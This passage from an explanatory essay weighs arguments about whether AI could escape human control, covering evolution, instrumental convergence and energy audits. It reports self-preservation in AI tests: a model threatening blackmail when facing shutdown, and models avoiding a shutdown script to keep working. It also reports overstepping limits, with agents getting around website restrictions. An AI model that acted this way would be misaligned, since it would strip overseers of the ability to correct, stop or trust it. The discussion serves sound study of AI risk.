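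He also describes a faster possibility, which avoids the problem of long generations. Businesses compete but don't usually have offspring. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all contained in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new place and hire staff around it. The copies would resemble the original, and markets would favour the systems that produced the most successful copies. Employees would keep their jobs if they fitted in. But as long as owners decide which copies to found, this is closer to breeding than to blind selection.

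The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions and doesn't predict that anything will meet them. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that people and AI wouldn't necessarily think as one even if selection acted on them together. A driver may depend on a navigation system, but the system is still an outside aid. In Shi's view, a person and an AI would form one mind only if they maintained and corrected shared memories over time and used them for many purposes. Nobody has shown that this happens.

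### Depending on others without obeying them

Permanent dependence on people would not refute the claim that intelligence can escape the constraints of biology. A machine that needs people to run its power station is still free of the limits that Price listed. Needing a species also doesn't mean being controlled by it. People need plants for food, plants and plankton to replenish oxygen, and bees for many crops, but farmers still decide where the wheat grows.

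Unlike wheat, which can't refuse to feed farmers, people can refuse to supply a machine with electricity. That gives them power over machines, provided they can agree to use it and can manage without the machines. Managing without them is getting harder. When METR tried to measure how much faster programmers work with AI, it needed them to do some of their tasks without it. METR (2026) found that between 30% and 50% of them had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

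Rainey's comparison with the complex cell is useful because both partners became indispensable, but only one gained control. The microbe that became the mitochondrion still supplies nearly all the cell's usable energy, but it has lost most of its genes, and the nucleus now controls it. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position even though they created AI.

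## Whether the danger depends on machines being alive

A machine could take control of people's surroundings without being alive, having experiences or understanding anything. Price based his worry about catastrophe on this possibility. He gives the example of a furniture factory, a "dumb optimizer" with a simple goal that works out how to produce vastly more by taking over resources people need to survive.

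Such a factory would have to be intelligent enough to recognise that steel and electricity in use elsewhere could go into making bookcases, find a way to get those resources, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. A machine that capable would probably also know that its owners never wanted so many bookcases. Knowing this would stop it only if its training had made it give weight to their wishes.

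The objections to the escape claim therefore differ greatly in how reassuring they are. If everything that evolves is alive, the factory might count as an organism, but people would still lose the same steel. If Jaeger is right that only self-maintaining organisms have goals of their own, the factory still works towards the goal its owners gave it. If living intelligence can do things that computation can't, people are safer only if the factory needs one of those abilities, such as improvising when someone cuts off its power. A factory that depends on people does give them a way to stop it, if they notice in time and can manage without what it makes.

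How far each objection helps also depends on where the danger comes from:

| Source of danger | What it requires | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved drives | Copying with inherited differences, under selection that nobody controls | Lasting human control over which systems spread |
| Instrumental convergence | Planning towards a goal, including one that people assigned | Goals that reliably include the right limits |
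| Life-like agency | The ability to get energy and make more of itself | Keeping machines from doing both |
| Human misuse | A machine that is useful to someone | Control over the people and institutions that use it |

### Drives without a history

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among humanity's primate ancestors, clever individuals gained status and left more offspring, so intelligence and dominance came to seem inseparable. But intelligence is only a means to an end, like horns or claws, and an animal's goals come from instincts that natural selection built into its nervous system. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to have no survival instinct and to serve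 whatever goals people set.

They support this by comparing intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear ranks, whereas males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. This is fair evidence that intelligence can exist with very different ambitions, but not that it can exist without a wish to survive, since all these animals flee or fight when something tries to kill them.

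The argument also assumes that people will keep control of which systems spread. Hendrycks doubts this, as do Müller and colleagues. And Zador and LeCun didn't consider that language models are linked to evolution through their training text, which evolved beings wrote. In a 2025 test, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that the manager who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer show it.

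A model can pick up something that works like a survival drive by imitating stories about one. This seems shallower than an instinct, because further training could remove it.

Geoffrey Hinton said of a similar test that chatbots "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the researchers had heavily prompted the behaviour. They had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then sent it an email saying that the company had abandoned that aim and so was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he answered with an argument about subgoals, which doesn't require such an instinct.

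### Staying on to finish the job

Some things help with almost any goal, such as resources, greater ability and not being switched off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the idea, known as instrumental convergence, that capable planners with very different goals will therefore seek the same few things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines agents modestly, as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Instrumental convergence concerns agents only in this sense, so they need not have evolved.

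*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell pressed Zador and LeCun on this point. In his example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability *p*, a person nearby will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a fear of death.

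LeCun replied that leaving out safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. A safeguard can work in this example. If pressing the button costs the robot a penalty *c*, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − *c*, so it presses only when *p*, the chance of being switched off, is greater than *c*. A penalty of 0.05 protects the person when that chance is 1% but not when it is 10%, and a penalty above 1 always protects the person.

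But the designer could set that penalty only because she knew about the button. Russell was worried about harms that designers fail to list, and LeCun had given an example when he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that people can correct such mistakes. Both are right about Facebook, so their disagreement is about whether people would always be able to correct them in time. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

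Zador objected instead that disabling the human is like solving *x* + *y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later judged in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that everyone had missed the proper question, which is how likely power-seeking is to be the best plan or to result from training.

Turner and colleagues tried to answer part of this in 2021 by counting the states an agent could end up in. In a simplified version, an agent can enter a shutdown state, where it must stay for ever, or a room with 99 other states, where it can choose any one to stay in for ever. If it cares only about where it ends up, and its favourite state is equally likely to be any of the 100, it will avoid shutdown 99 times out of 100.

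Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this method to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of 900 harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. Dreamland then contains 900 of the 999 states an agent could most prefer, so by this method about 90% of agents should go there and stay. But a sensible agent would surely treat those 900 states as much the same. If so, its behaviour depends on what it values, and the number of states is a poor guide to that.

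Thorstad also separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that AI agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might similarly have several goals that restrain one another. Russell has imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad suggested this to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do midway through a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

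### Goals that end with the task

Boudry accepts that evolution could give machines a will to survive but denies that planning alone would. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, a March 2026 essay in Human Progress, he argues that the word "goal" is misleading. An animal keeps its goals from one situation to the next and resists anyone who tries to change them, while a program's goals are narrow and end with the job. A chess engine about to deliver checkmate doesn't resist being switched off, even though that would stop it from winning. Designers can also make goals conditional by telling a system to pursue something only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

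In his later essay on what AI wants, Boudry adds that a single product may consist of dozens of models, each started for one brief job, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve.

The chess engine is a weak example, because it has no information about being unplugged and no move that would prevent it. Boudry gave a better one in an exchange with readers of Human Progress, saying that an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up would have no instinct for self-preservation. One reader replied that the drone would still have to preserve itself until it reached the target. Instrumental convergence requires no more than this, but it gives the drone a reason to survive only until the mission ends.

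Experiments with language models fit this narrower version. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep answering questions 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after it was told that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

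Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of test. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority.

Boudry interprets such results as role-play, because the same model resists under one wording and complies under another. He is probably right that they don't reveal a survival instinct, since one clear sentence would be unlikely to remove one. But Russell's robot has no survival instinct either, and these models avoided shutdown for the same reason it does. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that any goal that takes time to achieve creates a reason against shutdown, but rightly calls this "an incentive, not a prediction", since other reasons, such as an instruction to comply, can outweigh it.

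In the exchange with his readers, Boudry conceded that an AI could do great harm without caring about anything. But he argued that taking over the world against determined human resistance would require long-term planning and aims that stay stable in every context. He would call those real goals, and he thinks machines will have them only if people build or breed them in.

People have a commercial reason to build at least some of them in. A company that wants an agent to run a project for a month needs it to keep pursuing the aim through interruptions and setbacks. One of Boudry's readers observed that the length of tasks agents can handle has been doubling about every seven months. Conditional goals would still help with such agents, but only if they retain the condition as reliably as the aim.

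### Harm without much intelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks a machine that behaves like a simple organism is a nearer danger than the highly skilled planners that most of this debate concerns. Hossaini considers an intelligence explosion logically possible but biologically implausible, because intelligence by itself doesn't motivate anything. Agency in the strong biological sense belongs to systems that capture energy, use it to maintain themselves, and reproduce. Evolution produced such systems long before brains, and Hossaini writes that bacteria, which have no brains, kill more people than smart bombs do.

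Simple systems can also do surprisingly clever things when their bodies suit their surroundings. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number, by flying past the targets in a way that simplifies what they see. In a 1998 experiment, a crude robot with a small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its poor eyesight and limited movement made the problem easier. Hossaini argues that if a robot like that could make its own replacements, it could spread as smallpox or zebra mussels do.

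Smallpox is an odd example to pair with zebra mussels, because it is a virus and Hossaini doesn't count viruses as alive. If anything, the example strengthens the warning, because smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without the kind of agency Hossaini describes.

The claim that this danger is nearer is harder to accept. A robot that made its own replacements would need chips, which no machine can produce without a worldwide industry and the people who run it. A program that spread through other people's computers would avoid that problem by using its victims' hardware and electricity. Such a program could appear much sooner, but it would resemble a virus more than a bacterium because it would rely on its hosts' machinery to reproduce.

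Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital systems to detect any agency that has already emerged. Taken literally, the standards would ban solar-powered lawnmowers, so they would have to be limited to machines that also reproduce. The audits would have to be local, because the world's data centres draw about 47 gigawatts on average and a rogue program on 1,000 AI chips would draw about one megawatt, roughly one part in 47,000. Nobody would notice that in a global total, but the owner of the chips might notice it on the electricity bill.

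### Machines as tools

Those who deny that machines can be agents, as Jaeger does, can still expect AI to do terrible harm, but they attribute it to the people and institutions that build and use AI. Zador and LeCun end their article by saying that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under human command, and "we will have only ourselves to blame". In the debate with Russell, LeCun called the occasional failure to keep corporations and governments in line with the public good a more immediate existential threat than AI. West Virginia University's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* (2024) quotes Joseph Jones, who similarly fears that "our humanity hasn't kept up with our technology".

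This danger doesn't require machines that evolve, reproduce or plan to survive. Bengio pointed out that it doesn't require superintelligence either, since one greedy or careless person could release something dangerous. The danger also grows as AI concentrates power among fewer people.

Even if machines are only tools, they can cause harm that nobody ordered. Nobody told Price's factory to take the steel, for example. Someone who rejects machine agency can say the factory was badly designed, as they might say of a boiler that bursts, but that doesn't make the people near it any safer.

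### One workaround, four explanations

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to collect some data, and the agent gets around a restriction to deliver it without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several roughly similar cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The company found minimal real-world impact.

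For evolved drives to explain why agents break restrictions, agents that did so would need to have left more copies of themselves in the past. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened. Ordinary training might have had a similar effect, though, if it rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they sometimes broke restrictions to do so. In that case, people trained the habit into them by accident, and better rewards should reduce it.

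Instrumental convergence fits the case more directly, because the restriction was an obstacle and getting past obstacles helps with nearly every task. In September 2026, after more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic identified "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The word "narrow" fits Boudry's view as well as Russell's. Boudry warns that present agents are unpredictable enough to be risky with real accounts, but he would expect them to have no further use for the data once they hand it over.

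Researchers could test this. If the agent respects the restriction once someone tells it that the restriction matters more than the task, it was probably just trying to finish the task. If it secretly keeps its new access after delivering the data, when no remaining task requires it, it has begun to act like something with longer-term aims.

The agent would not cause alarm by Hossaini's standard, because it ran on its operator's electricity and did not reproduce. An energy audit would have found only a computer running normally. A safety test based on the definition of life can therefore miss an agent that breaks into a system without appearing alive.

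On the tool view, Anthropic's staff chose the task, gave the agent internet access and failed to foresee what it would do. The company's response fits this view. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It could do this without deciding whether Claude had goals. However, Rijo notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred, so outsiders can't tell whether the workarounds were rare or common.
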